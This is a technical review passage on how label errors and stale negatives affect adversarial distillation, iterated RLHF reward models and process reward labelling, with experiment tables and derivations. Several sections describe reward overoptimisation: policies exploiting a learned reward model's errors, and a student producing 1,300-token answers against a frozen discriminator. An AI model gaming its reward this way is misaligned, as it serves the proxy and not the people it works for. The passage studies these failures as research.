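The grades may overstate the student's quality, however. Its answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training, and automatic judges often favour longer answers. Ye and colleagues also chose each run's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, among those with an acceptable answer length. Human evaluation is more reassuring. In almost all comparisons with the original and fine-tuned models, annotators preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time.

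The most relevant experiment compares a co-trained discriminator with a frozen one. For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues warmed up the student for one epoch, trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs, and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of training against this discriminator, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. The co-trained discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps.

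The frozen discriminator's negatives all came from a student at the start of adversarial training, so its labels should have contained fewer mislabelled successes than the co-trained discriminator's. The frozen discriminator still failed first, so in this set-up being out of date did more harm than the extra label noise that comes with refitting. The evidence is a single comparison with answer length as the main sign of failure, and the frozen discriminator may also have overfitted after two epochs on a single student's answers.

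GAD also depends on keeping the discriminator and student evenly matched. A seven-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.7 without student warm-up and 49.0 without discriminator warm-up, compared with 49.2 from supervised fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop without student warm-up to a discriminator that can tell the two sources apart too easily. Increasing the discriminator from three to seven billion parameters also lowered a three-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Both results are consistent with the discriminator overfitting to the source of an answer. *TAD* (2026), which applies adversarial distillation to robot policies, starts the student from a different set of demonstrations and has no separate discriminator warm-up.

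The Bradley–Terry loss beat cross-entropy in GAD, 48.9 to 47.9, whereas SPACE's cross-entropy beat SPIN's pairwise loss. These findings are compatible. In GAD, GRPO compares each score with the average for the same prompt, so the absolute level of the discriminator's scores doesn't affect the student. In SPIN, the scores are the model's own log-probabilities, and a loss that depends only on the differences between them lets the reference answers become less likely.

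### Keeping old negatives

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) changed only the answers that GAD's discriminator trains against. Standard GAD uses only the latest student's answers, so the answers the discriminator trains against change after every update. If the student temporarily stops making a mistake, that mistake drops out of the discriminator's training data even though the student could make it again. Ma and colleagues therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps. The student still trains only on its fresh answers.

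Their analysis begins with the ideal score. Fix a prompt, and let τ(y) be the teacher's probability of answer y and q(y) its probability among the negatives. For two answers i and j, the teacher gives i and the negatives give j with probability τ(i)q(j), and the reverse has probability τ(j)q(i). If d is the score of i minus the score of j, these pairs contribute

−τ(i)q(j) log σ(d) − τ(j)q(i) log σ(−d)

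This is smallest when d = log[τ(i)q(j) / (τ(j)q(i))]. The score that satisfies this for every pair is

r(y) = log[τ(y)/q(y)] + a constant for the prompt

It is again a log density ratio, and q is the whole pool of negatives, so changing the pool changes the reward.

Their example has two kinds of answer. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the opposite. If all the negatives come from the current student, the ideal score of A exceeds that of B by log 16, or 2.77. If half come instead from recent students that gave each answer half the time, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to 2.01. Ma and colleagues describe this mixing as protection against overreacting to one snapshot of the student.

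In that example the student has just got worse, since it now gives A less often than before. The pool has a different effect on a student that is improving. The first row below is theirs, and the others use the same formula.

| A among current answers | A among older answers | Gap, fresh negatives | Gap, half older negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 2.77 | 2.01 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.39 | 2.01 |
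| 80% | 50% | 0 | 0.77 |

When the student is improving, its older samples contain fewer good answers, so mixing them into the negatives raises the reward for A. Tangkaratt and colleagues get the same dilution from non-expert samples. In the last row, the student already matches the teacher, but the mixed pool still rewards A and would push the student past the teacher's 80% until the pool caught up.

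The paper's other two results are weaker than they might seem. One shows that a low loss on the mixed batch requires a fairly low loss on the older comparisons. The other shows that mixing reduces the error in the learned reward, but it assumes most of what needs proving, namely that mixing lowers the variance by more than the squared bias it adds.

Ma and colleagues trained two students on about 192,000 answers from GPT-5 Chat, with three paired runs for each student. Both methods in a pair started from the same warmed-up checkpoint. Older comparisons replaced fresh ones, so the discriminator trained on no extra data. Three judge models graded the answers on four test sets. The table shows the average scores, and 50 again means parity with a reference answer.

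| Student | Judge | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

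Persistent negatives raised GAD's average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points, and scores were higher with them in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. The combinations share prompts and grading rules, so they are not independent tests, as Ma and colleagues point out. For the Qwen student, the gain was at least as large as GAD's advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

In one run of 748 updates, the team also measured, just before each update, how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's fresh one. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 0.894 to 0.903. The standard deviation of accuracy over time fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and the number of measurements below 0.5 fell from six to one.

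Ma and colleagues write about a moving target and never mention label noise, so they do not claim that this cures mislabelled successes. The accuracy figures are not evidence that the student had become hard to tell from the teacher. If a share κ of the student's answers came from the teacher's distribution, the discriminator could only guess on those pairs, and its accuracy could not exceed 1 − κ/2. An average accuracy of 0.894 therefore limits κ to about 0.21. The share of answers that are as good as the teacher's could be much higher, since a discriminator can recognise the student by its style, but nobody measured that share.

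The dips in accuracy also fit a moving target better than they fit label noise. Mislabelled successes that look like the teacher's answers would pull accuracy down only towards 0.5. The lowest accuracy in the GAD run was 0.414, so the discriminator scored the student's answer higher on most pairs. This would happen if the student had just found something the discriminator overrates. However, there were only six dips in 748 updates, and each student produced its own negatives, so accuracy depends on the student as well as the discriminator.

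The older negatives were probably less contaminated, so the experiment cannot rule out dilution as part of the benefit. But the pool covers only the last 16 steps, so if κ had risen steadily from 0 to 0.9 over the run, the pool would have lowered a batch's contamination by about half a percentage point. Dilution that small seems too weak to explain the gains, unless the student's quality varied widely from step to step. An experiment could separate the two explanations by deleting from the pool every answer that a judge rates as equal to the teacher's, while keeping the age of the remaining answers the same.

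The SPIN experiments also offer weak evidence that keeping the model's older answers as negatives may help. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues trained on the model's answers from the latest two rounds, and their scores rose throughout. Li and colleagues did the same in their SPIN baseline, which improved in every round on two of three models. The T-SPIN and SPACE papers describe training SPIN on the latest answers only, and in both papers its scores peaked and then fell. Differences in benchmarks and number of rounds could also explain the contrast. Old negatives alone are not enough, since both SPIN and SPACE gained more from regenerating the model's answers than from further training on a fixed set.

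### Labelling reasoning by its answer

For tasks with a definite answer, a developer can avoid most mislabelled successes without a better loss. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward from experts' written reasoning. They argue that labelling all expert reasoning positive and all policy reasoning negative teaches the discriminator about style. Their method, R-AIRL, sorts the data differently:

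- The positives are the expert's reasoning and any policy reasoning that reaches the same final answer.
- The negatives are policy reasoning that reaches a different answer, and expert reasoning with errors inserted.

The positives and negatives now both include policy text and text in the expert's style, so the reward model can't infer the label from either feature alone. As the policy improves, more of its solutions are labeled positive, while corrupted expert solutions ensure that there are always negatives. Some labels are still wrong, for instance when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer. R-AIRL needs no external checker, but it uses the expert's final answer as an answer key, so it would not transfer to essays or advice.

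The discriminator can judge the last token only (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

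Across three datasets and three models, the best version of R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. The sparse version was the best of the three versions in seven of the nine. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability of dense rewards to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens. The labels probably contribute too. A solution that goes wrong in its last line contains many correct steps, and dense training labels them all negative, much as GAIL does with the early steps of a failed episode. All three versions included 250 steps of discriminator warm-up before joint training with the policy, so warm-up alone did not prevent the instability.

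In some runs, the learned reward rose or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50% without a lasting gain in correct answers. Accuracy near 50% is therefore ambiguous here too, and the team treats it as success only if the policy's answers also improve.

The failed dense run on GSM8K gives some evidence about reward collapse. The Qwen2.5-7B policy answered only 38.4% of the problems correctly, but accuracy rose to 55.7% when the learned reward was used to select the best of 16 sampled answers. The reward was therefore still useful for separating good answers from bad ones, although training on it had produced a poor policy. Dense rewards also helped locate mistakes. When the team inserted an error into a correct solution, the Llama-based discriminator's sharpest drop in reward fell within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance.

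## Iterated RLHF: preference labels as the responses improve

R-AIRL could sort a policy's solutions into positives and negatives because each maths problem had a known answer. Advice and essays have no answer key, so developers ask people to compare responses. Iterated RLHF therefore has no fixed negative class, and an excellent response can lose a comparison even when the label is correct. A label is wrong only if it ranks the worse response higher, and the chance of that depends on how close the two responses are in quality.

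### How often annotators pick the worse response

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the worse response with probability 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the gap in true reward between the two.

| Gap Δ | Chance of a reversed label | Chance that two annotators agree | Labels needed to tell which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 10 |
| 1 | 27% | 61% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 53% | 68 |
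| 0.1 | 48% | 50% | 1,600 |

The last column gives the number of labels needed to put the estimated gap two standard errors from zero, which is 4/(Δ²p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a reversed label. By this measure, learning which response is better takes about 170 times as many labels at a gap of 0.1 as at a gap of 2. The gap is 20 times smaller, which alone would require 400 times as many labels, but each label on the closer pair is about 2.4 times as informative about the score difference. Requiring a majority vote to be right 95% of the time is stricter and gives a larger multiple, with 3 annotators needed at a gap of 2 and about 1,080 at a gap of 0.1.

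Developers rarely collect that many labels on one pair. A reward model combines evidence from many pairs that differ in similar ways, so these numbers are how many labels it needs across those pairs to learn a distinction, such as the one between a clear explanation and a slightly clearer one.

The usual loss already allows for reversed labels. Suppose annotators pick response A over response B with probability P, and the reward model scores A higher by d. The average loss on this pair is

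−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d)

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − P, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = P, which makes d equal to the true gap. Learning the size of the gap requires the reversals, because d would grow without limit if the better response always won. As the policy improves and gaps shrink, each label carries less information about which response is better, but the ideal reward stays correct. In GAIL, by contrast, a rising κ changes the ideal score.

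In an experiment at Meta, disagreement among annotators hardly reduced what reward models learned. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators compared each pair in a sample of user conversations, and the team trained reward models on three versions of the labels. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the starting model was 66.8% accurate. Training only on unanimous labels raised accuracy to 70.9%, training on every label, including contradictory ones, raised it to 70.6%, and training on a single random label per pair raised it to 71.0%.

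Disagreement did make the evaluation misleading. When the test used one random label per pair, all three trained models scored between 58.9% and 60.2%, and the starting model scored 59.0%. A developer with only single labels could have concluded that training had barely helped.

Careless errors on top of the Bradley–Terry noise do more damage because they shrink the learned reward gaps. If a random 25% of labels are flipped, the ideal learned gap falls from 2 to 0.80 for a clear pair and from 0.1 to 0.05 for a close one, and no learned gap can exceed 1.10. The responses keep their order, and the robust preference losses are designed to restore the original gap sizes.

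### Mistakes that annotators share

More labels do not correct a mistake that annotators tend to share. Suppose they treat a padded answer as if its reward were 0.5 higher than it is. If the padded answer is worse by 2, it wins 18% of comparisons instead of 12%, and the reward model still ranks it lower. If it is worse by only 0.1, it wins 60%, and the reward model learns to score it 0.4 higher than the better answer. Collecting more comparisons makes this wrong estimate more precise.

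A labeling bias of fixed size reverses the ranking of two responses only when the gap in their quality is smaller than the bias. As the policy improves, more pairs have gaps this small, so a bias that was harmless early on can later decide most comparisons. *Llama 2*, Meta's 2023 report on its chat models, gives an example from human evaluation. On some factual questions, both competing models answered correctly, and annotators preferred the Llama 2 model's response for its style.

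Annotators may also lack the information they need to judge the responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of labelling similar sets of pairs. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and task descriptions increased the gain to 1.1 points, and also letting annotators use search engines and strong language models increased it to 3.2. Access to a search engine should have made little difference if the original mistakes had come only from close pairs. An invented fact can convince everyone who does not check it, so these errors are likely to be in the same direction.

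In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preference models (Anthropic's term for reward models) were confidently wrong on three test comparisons between a response that admitted ignorance and one that sounded thorough but was misleading. The team had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts. This is only weak evidence against the labels, though, because Anthropic's researchers wrote the worst of the misleading responses themselves, and it probably looked unlike anything in the training data.

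Some disagreement reflects real differences in preference rather than noise or bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. If users split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same reward, although every user may have a strong preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators sometimes choose without having any underlying preference. Their labels only waste effort if they choose at random, but introduce a bias if the order or wording of the question decides the choice.

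Agreement rates cannot show whether annotators are careful or share the same biases. In *TaP* (2025), language models used as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and people agreed close to 80% of the time on the same 300 pairs. Either greater care or shared biases could explain the models' higher agreement.

### Do the pairs get harder over the rounds?

Human annotators typically agree on 60–75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). If annotators are independent and share no bias, this corresponds to gaps of roughly 1 to 1.8. The higher agreement in *TaP* corresponds to a gap of about 2, perhaps because each of its pairs came from two different language models.

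People also disagree with themselves. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% for pairs they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% for those rated "slightly better". The sample is small, but Bradley–Terry predicts this pattern. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, which would exclude more and more of the data as a policy improved.

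The best-known evidence that paired responses become closer comes from *Llama 2*. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, usually between responses from two variants of the latest model. Annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the response they chose. The table shows the percentage of comparisons on which each reward model agreed with the annotator.

| Reward model and its own test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
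|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 |

Annotators also agreed more often on the more distinct pairs. Over the batches, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" ratings rose sharply, while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. *Llama 2* attributes this to better models, which left annotators choosing between two equally good responses.

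Better models are only one possible cause. The team also asked annotators to write progressively harder prompts and hold more multi-turn conversations, and the average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens. Annotators may have found long, difficult exchanges harder to judge even when one response was clearly better. A cleaner test would have used the prompts from the first batch with the later models.

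A changing mix of pairs also makes a reward model look worse than it is. If 10% of the helpfulness pairs moved from the clearest category to the least clear one, average accuracy would fall by 2.6 points even though the reward model had not changed.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's final preference model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the original model, 70% on comparisons of responses that an earlier preference model had selected as the best of several, and 67% on comparisons from the weekly updated models. If these accuracies are read as Bradley–Terry probabilities, they correspond to gaps of about 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71. Establishing the better response would then take about twice as many labels for the last group as for the first, far less than the 170-fold increase in the extreme case. The true increase may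 be larger than twofold, because Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the annotator expressed only the weakest degree of preference.

Calibration helps show whether a drop in accuracy comes from noisier labels or a worse reward model, which accuracy alone cannot show. If a reward model predicts that the higher-scoring response will win 60% of the time and it does, the drop reflects close pairs. If the prediction is 90% and the response still wins only 60% of the time, the reward model overestimates the gap. Anthropic reports that its preference models for helpfulness were very well calibrated on ordinary test data, but that calibration worsened at higher scores. Anthropic also trained two preference models on separate halves of the data and optimised a policy against one of them. Their scores were similar at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the model used for training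 gave clearly higher scores. Some of the problem at high scores therefore came from the reward model's own errors.

Nie and colleagues' data separate staleness from label noise more directly. Their annotators compared responses either in stored conversations or while chatting live. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on each new batch before and after the team added that batch to its training data.

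| Batch (2024) | Stored, before | Stored, after | Live, before | Live, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| November | 55.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| December | 61.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 66.9 |

The old reward model was close to guessing on new live conversations because it had gone out of date. Noisy labels cannot explain its poor accuracy, because retraining made the same labels much more predictable, assuming the team kept the test pairs out of the training data.

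Accuracy after retraining also did not decline over the batches, although most new versions of the chat model increased user engagement. This contrasts with the results from *Llama 2* and Anthropic. Three months may be too short for a trend to appear. Nie and colleagues also drew some of their alternative responses from a pool of models or from expert-designed rewriting prompts, which could keep the two responses in a pair more different.

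A developer can therefore influence the noise by choosing which responses to compare. Anthropic collected data from several snapshots of the policy, mainly to preserve diversity, and pairs from different snapshots are also likely to differ more in quality. However, pairs with a clear winner do not teach the reward model to distinguish a good response from a slightly better one. By contrast, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public ranking of language models by user votes, concentrates votes on closely matched models because their order is the most uncertain.

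### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Human studies cannot easily show whether repeated refitting stops overoptimisation, because nobody knows the true reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, adapted the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated annotator. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the learned reward models had 70 million. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

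1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. A new reward model trained on the resulting comparisons.
3. The policy trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps, with a KL penalty so small that the policy could move far from its starting point.

The team varied how to combine the data from different rounds, which reward models to use, and where to start the policy. Each configuration ran with eight random seeds, except one that ran with four. The evaluation used 2,000 instructions that the policy had not trained on.

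When all data were pooled and the policy was reset to its original fine-tuned version each round, the gap between the learned and gold scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, falling below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence with every method of combining the data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

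Average scores also showed only part of the problem. In every round, the full distributions of learned and gold scores moved apart again at high divergence, most rapidly in the first.

#### Data and reward models

Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best gold scores. Training on a sample from all rounds, equal in size to the latest round, did slightly better than training on the latest round alone. By the fourth round, the pooled set held four times as many comparisons as either alternative, so most of its advantage probably came from the amount of data rather than its age.

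Combining old reward models worked less well than pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did not clearly beat using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one nearly matched pooling the data by the fourth round.

#### Where the policy starts

Resetting the policy to its fine-tuned starting point every round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round kept their faults, and on average they overoptimised again in the second round and did not get back above a gold score of zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy: the policy's responses became less varied, so it had fewer alternatives to learn from.

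A compromise is to start each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. With this method, results improved steadily on average, but runs that had severely overoptimised did not recover. A better reward model can lower the score of a bad response, but the policy must still produce better responses before training can reinforce them.

Meta's production system recovered from a similar failure. Version 12 of its chat model won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to the reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% according to the one trained on internal conversations. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team then capped such win rates at 65% and changed its annotation guidelines and data, and the next three versions improved engagement again. Each version was trained from the original Llama 3.1 model, which resembles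 the reset in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. But the team changed several things at once, so the reset may not have caused the recovery.

#### The labels contained no random flips

Wolf and colleagues adapted their set-up from Coste and colleagues, who flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. Wolf and colleagues describe no such step in the main text or in the appendix that lists their training settings, and the gold model's preference determined each of their labels. The overoptimisation that remained after four rounds therefore appears to have arisen without label noise.

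This also limits what the study shows about human feedback. A perfect annotator labels a pair with a gap of 0.1 correctly every time, so labels stay reliable as pairs get closer. Human annotators would reverse almost half of such labels. The gains might then flatten earlier, and pooling might become more valuable because the reward model would need more comparisons. One could test this by keeping the same gold model but drawing each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The error rate would rise as the policy's responses became closer in quality. Flipping a constant 25% of labels would not reproduce this rise, because it affects clear and close pairs equally.

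The flattening also does not show that the process had reached a stable point. Wolf and colleagues note that guarantees from performative prediction require the policy's outputs to change only gradually with the reward model. PPO can turn a small change in the reward into a large change in the policy, so those guarantees do not apply.

### Pooling old and new comparisons

A pooled dataset mixes early comparisons, which are mostly clear, with later ones that contain more reversed labels. Such mixing is a problem for contaminated pools of demonstrations and policy samples, where a good sample's chance of a negative label depends on the round. Preference data don't have this problem as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the same true reward explains the labels from every round and minimizes the loss for any mixture of clear and close pairs. A developer therefore doesn't need to estimate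 each round's error rate or give the later labels less weight. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) similarly treats each label as a random draw from a fixed preference probability and updates the policies on all the data collected so far.

Anthropic tested the value of the later comparisons in a controlled experiment. It trained one preference model on about 44,000 comparisons from the original model and another on about 15,000 from each of the three stages of data collection, keeping the total size and all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the preference model with mixed data. Accuracy suggests that a larger share of the mixed data's labels were reversed, but its information about good responses more than made up for the noise.

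Pooling can still fail if the labels from different rounds reflect different standards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this "annotator drift" as a common error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines largely constant, which they say made their batches compatible. Their final reward model, trained on all the data, was 74.2% accurate on stored conversations from the September batch, compared with 72.5% for the model trained when that batch was new.

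Old responses can also prevent forgetting. The *Llama 2* team at first fine-tuned each version only on the best responses from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhymes. The team reports that adding the best responses from all earlier versions largely solved the problem, but gives no figures.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Pooling has another weakness if the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere. It then fits best where it has the most data, and early comparisons may pull it towards distinctions that no longer matter. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons from the original policy do not then give the best reward model for the current one. They propose to reuse the old labels but give each pair the weight

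w = [π_new(y_w) × π_new(y_l)] / [π_old(y_w) × π_old(y_l)]

where y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected responses, and π_old and π_new are the original and current policies' probabilities of writing them. The annotator's choice does not depend on which policy wrote the responses, so its probability cancels out. The weights therefore correct for which pairs the current policy would produce and leave the error rate of each pair as it was.

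This requires much more data. The paper's error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so a maximum weight of 10 requires roughly 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If the policy has improved, the pairs with the largest weights also tend to be those with two good responses, where the labels are least informative.

In practice, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a pair that the new policy is a million times more likely to write gets only about 1.4% more weight. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, each time measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

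The full method worked well on summarisation. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, and over three seeds the win rate of a one-billion-parameter policy against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. A single-seed comparison shows where the gain came from:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset of the value network and optimiser | 60.0% |
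| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retrained reward model | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrained reward models | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone gave 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with one retrained reward model. The weights were nearly equal, so they may not have caused the rest. A retrained reward model probably makes slightly different mistakes from the old one, which could stop the policy from exploiting the same errors. Retraining with exactly equal weights would test this explanation. Ackermann and colleagues also tried stronger weights, up to a power of 0.03. Every setting beat PPO, but stronger weights did not consistently give better results.

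Another approach uses the current policy's responses without human labels. The method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model on old preferences and keeps adapting it to the policy's latest responses during PPO, which sped up training in the paper's experiment. Generating synthetic labels for the new responses was less reliable. When Ackermann and colleagues retrained a reward model on such labels, the one-billion-parameter policy's win rate on summarisation averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, and varied much more between seeds.

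## Self-training: labels produced by the model or its rollouts

In adversarial imitation, a better policy produces more false negatives, and in iterated RLHF it produces closer comparisons. Self-training can shift the errors in the opposite direction. The clearest case is the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Human labels for steps are expensive, so developers often have a language model try to finish the solution several times from each step, and label the step by whether those attempts reach the known answer. If the policy makes the attempts, the labels change as it improves.

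### Labelling a step by trying to finish from it

A common rule makes 8 attempts and calls the step correct if any of them succeeds. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p from a correct step and r from a wrong one. The second probability isn't zero, because the policy may notice the mistake and fix it, or reach the right answer by luck. Then

share of correct steps labelled wrong = (1 − p)⁸

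share of wrong steps labelled correct = 1 − (1 − r)⁸

| p | r | Correct steps labelled wrong | Wrong steps labelled correct | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 43% | 8% | 25% |
| 30% | 3% | 6% | 22% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.4% | 57% | 29% |
| 80% | 30% | under 0.001% | 94% | 47% |

The pairs of p and r are only illustrative, but a policy that gets better at both finishing and recovering will move down a table like this one. False negatives almost vanish, false positives come to make up most of the errors, and the labels are most accurate around the middle of training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) note in *Rate or Fate?* that both error rates may drift when a policy and its source of reward change together, and here the direction of that drift is predictable.

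More attempts don't help. With 32 attempts, false negatives in the first row fall to 3%, but false positives rise to 28%, and in the third row false positives reach 97%. Requiring two successes out of 8 works well in the third row, with 4% false negatives and 19% false positives, but in the first row it would reject 81% of the correct steps. A developer would therefore have to change the rule as the policy improves.

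Some of this is noise only if the label is supposed to mean "this step is correct". The share of successful attempts is an unbiased estimate of the policy's chance of success from that point, which reinforcement learning often needs and which should rise as the policy improves. The any-success rule exaggerates that chance, since a 30% chance of recovery becomes a positive label 94% of the time. For a developer who wants to find mistakes in reasoning, even the exact chance of success is the wrong target.

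### Comparing rollout labels with human ones

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checked rollout labels against ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. Four labelling models made 8 attempts from each step. The researchers also measured how often each model solved the question from scratch.

Labels that put the first error too early (false negatives) came mostly from questions that the labelling model rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that put the error too late came mostly from questions it usually solved, but for a Llama model these late labels were spread more evenly. This fits the arithmetic, although the results compare different questions at one moment and don't follow one policy over time.

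Among solutions in which the labelling model found no error, undetected errors were rarer on the questions it usually solved. This does not necessarily mean that the model caught a larger share of the errors on those questions, because the proportion of positive labels that are wrong also depends on how many solutions contain errors. If solutions to easy questions contain few wrong steps, most positive labels can be right even when the model misses nearly every wrong step.

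Ding and colleagues' correction divides the success rate from a step by the labelling model's success rate from the start of the question, and caps the result at 1. A correct step with p = 10% on a question the model solves 10% of the time and one with p = 50% on a question it solves half the time both score 1. A wrong step scores 0.1 in the first row of the table (1% divided by 10%) and 0.2 in the third (10% divided by 50%). With exact success rates, the correction would remove most of the dependence on the policy's skill. But the rates are estimated from a limited number of attempts, and at p = 10%, all 8 attempts fail 43% of the time. *SCAN* applies these soft labels only near the first apparent error, where the labels are least precise.

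On ProcessBench, a reward model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. A seven-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 59.1 when trained on the corrected data, compared with 56.5 when trained on human labels. Without the correction, the model quickly overfitted to the noise. The labels came from several models of different strength, which partly substitute for a policy at different stages of training, but each of those models stayed fixed.

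### Reflection-aware correction and relabelling

Xie, Xu and colleagues (January 2026) address the same two errors differently in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They argue that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning itself and shouldn't depend on which policy continues from it. They attribute false positives to policies that recover after a wrong step, and false negatives to policies that go wrong after a correct one.

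Their first remedy targets false positives. A judge model reads each successful attempt and checks whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step in question. If it does, the attempt counts as a failure for that step. The filter would still miss a mistake if the policy reached the right answer without mentioning it. The table shows, in per cent, how well the labels match human ones when the judge is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. F1 combines precision and recall.

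| Labelling model | Accuracy, rollouts alone | F1, rollouts alone | Accuracy, with judge | F1, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | 52.1 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0 | 55.1 | 67.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1 | 54.9 | 66.7 | 68.0 |

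Larger labelling models did not produce clearly better labels. Their extra false positives may have cancelled out the false negatives they avoided, but overall accuracy cannot confirm this.

The second remedy relabels the data in rounds. Xie and colleagues train a reward model on the filtered labels and have it rescore every step. They replace a label with the model's score when the two differ by more than a threshold. They then retrain, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. The next table shows what each remedy added for a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on 128,000 solutions.

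| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts alone | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| With reflection-aware correction | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| With correction and relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The gain in finding errors is large, but the gain in choosing answers is less impressive. The policy's single most likely answer was right 72.7% of the time, and a majority vote over the 8 answers was right 75.8% of the time. The uncorrected reward model thus did worse than using no reward model, and the fully corrected one only matched the majority vote.

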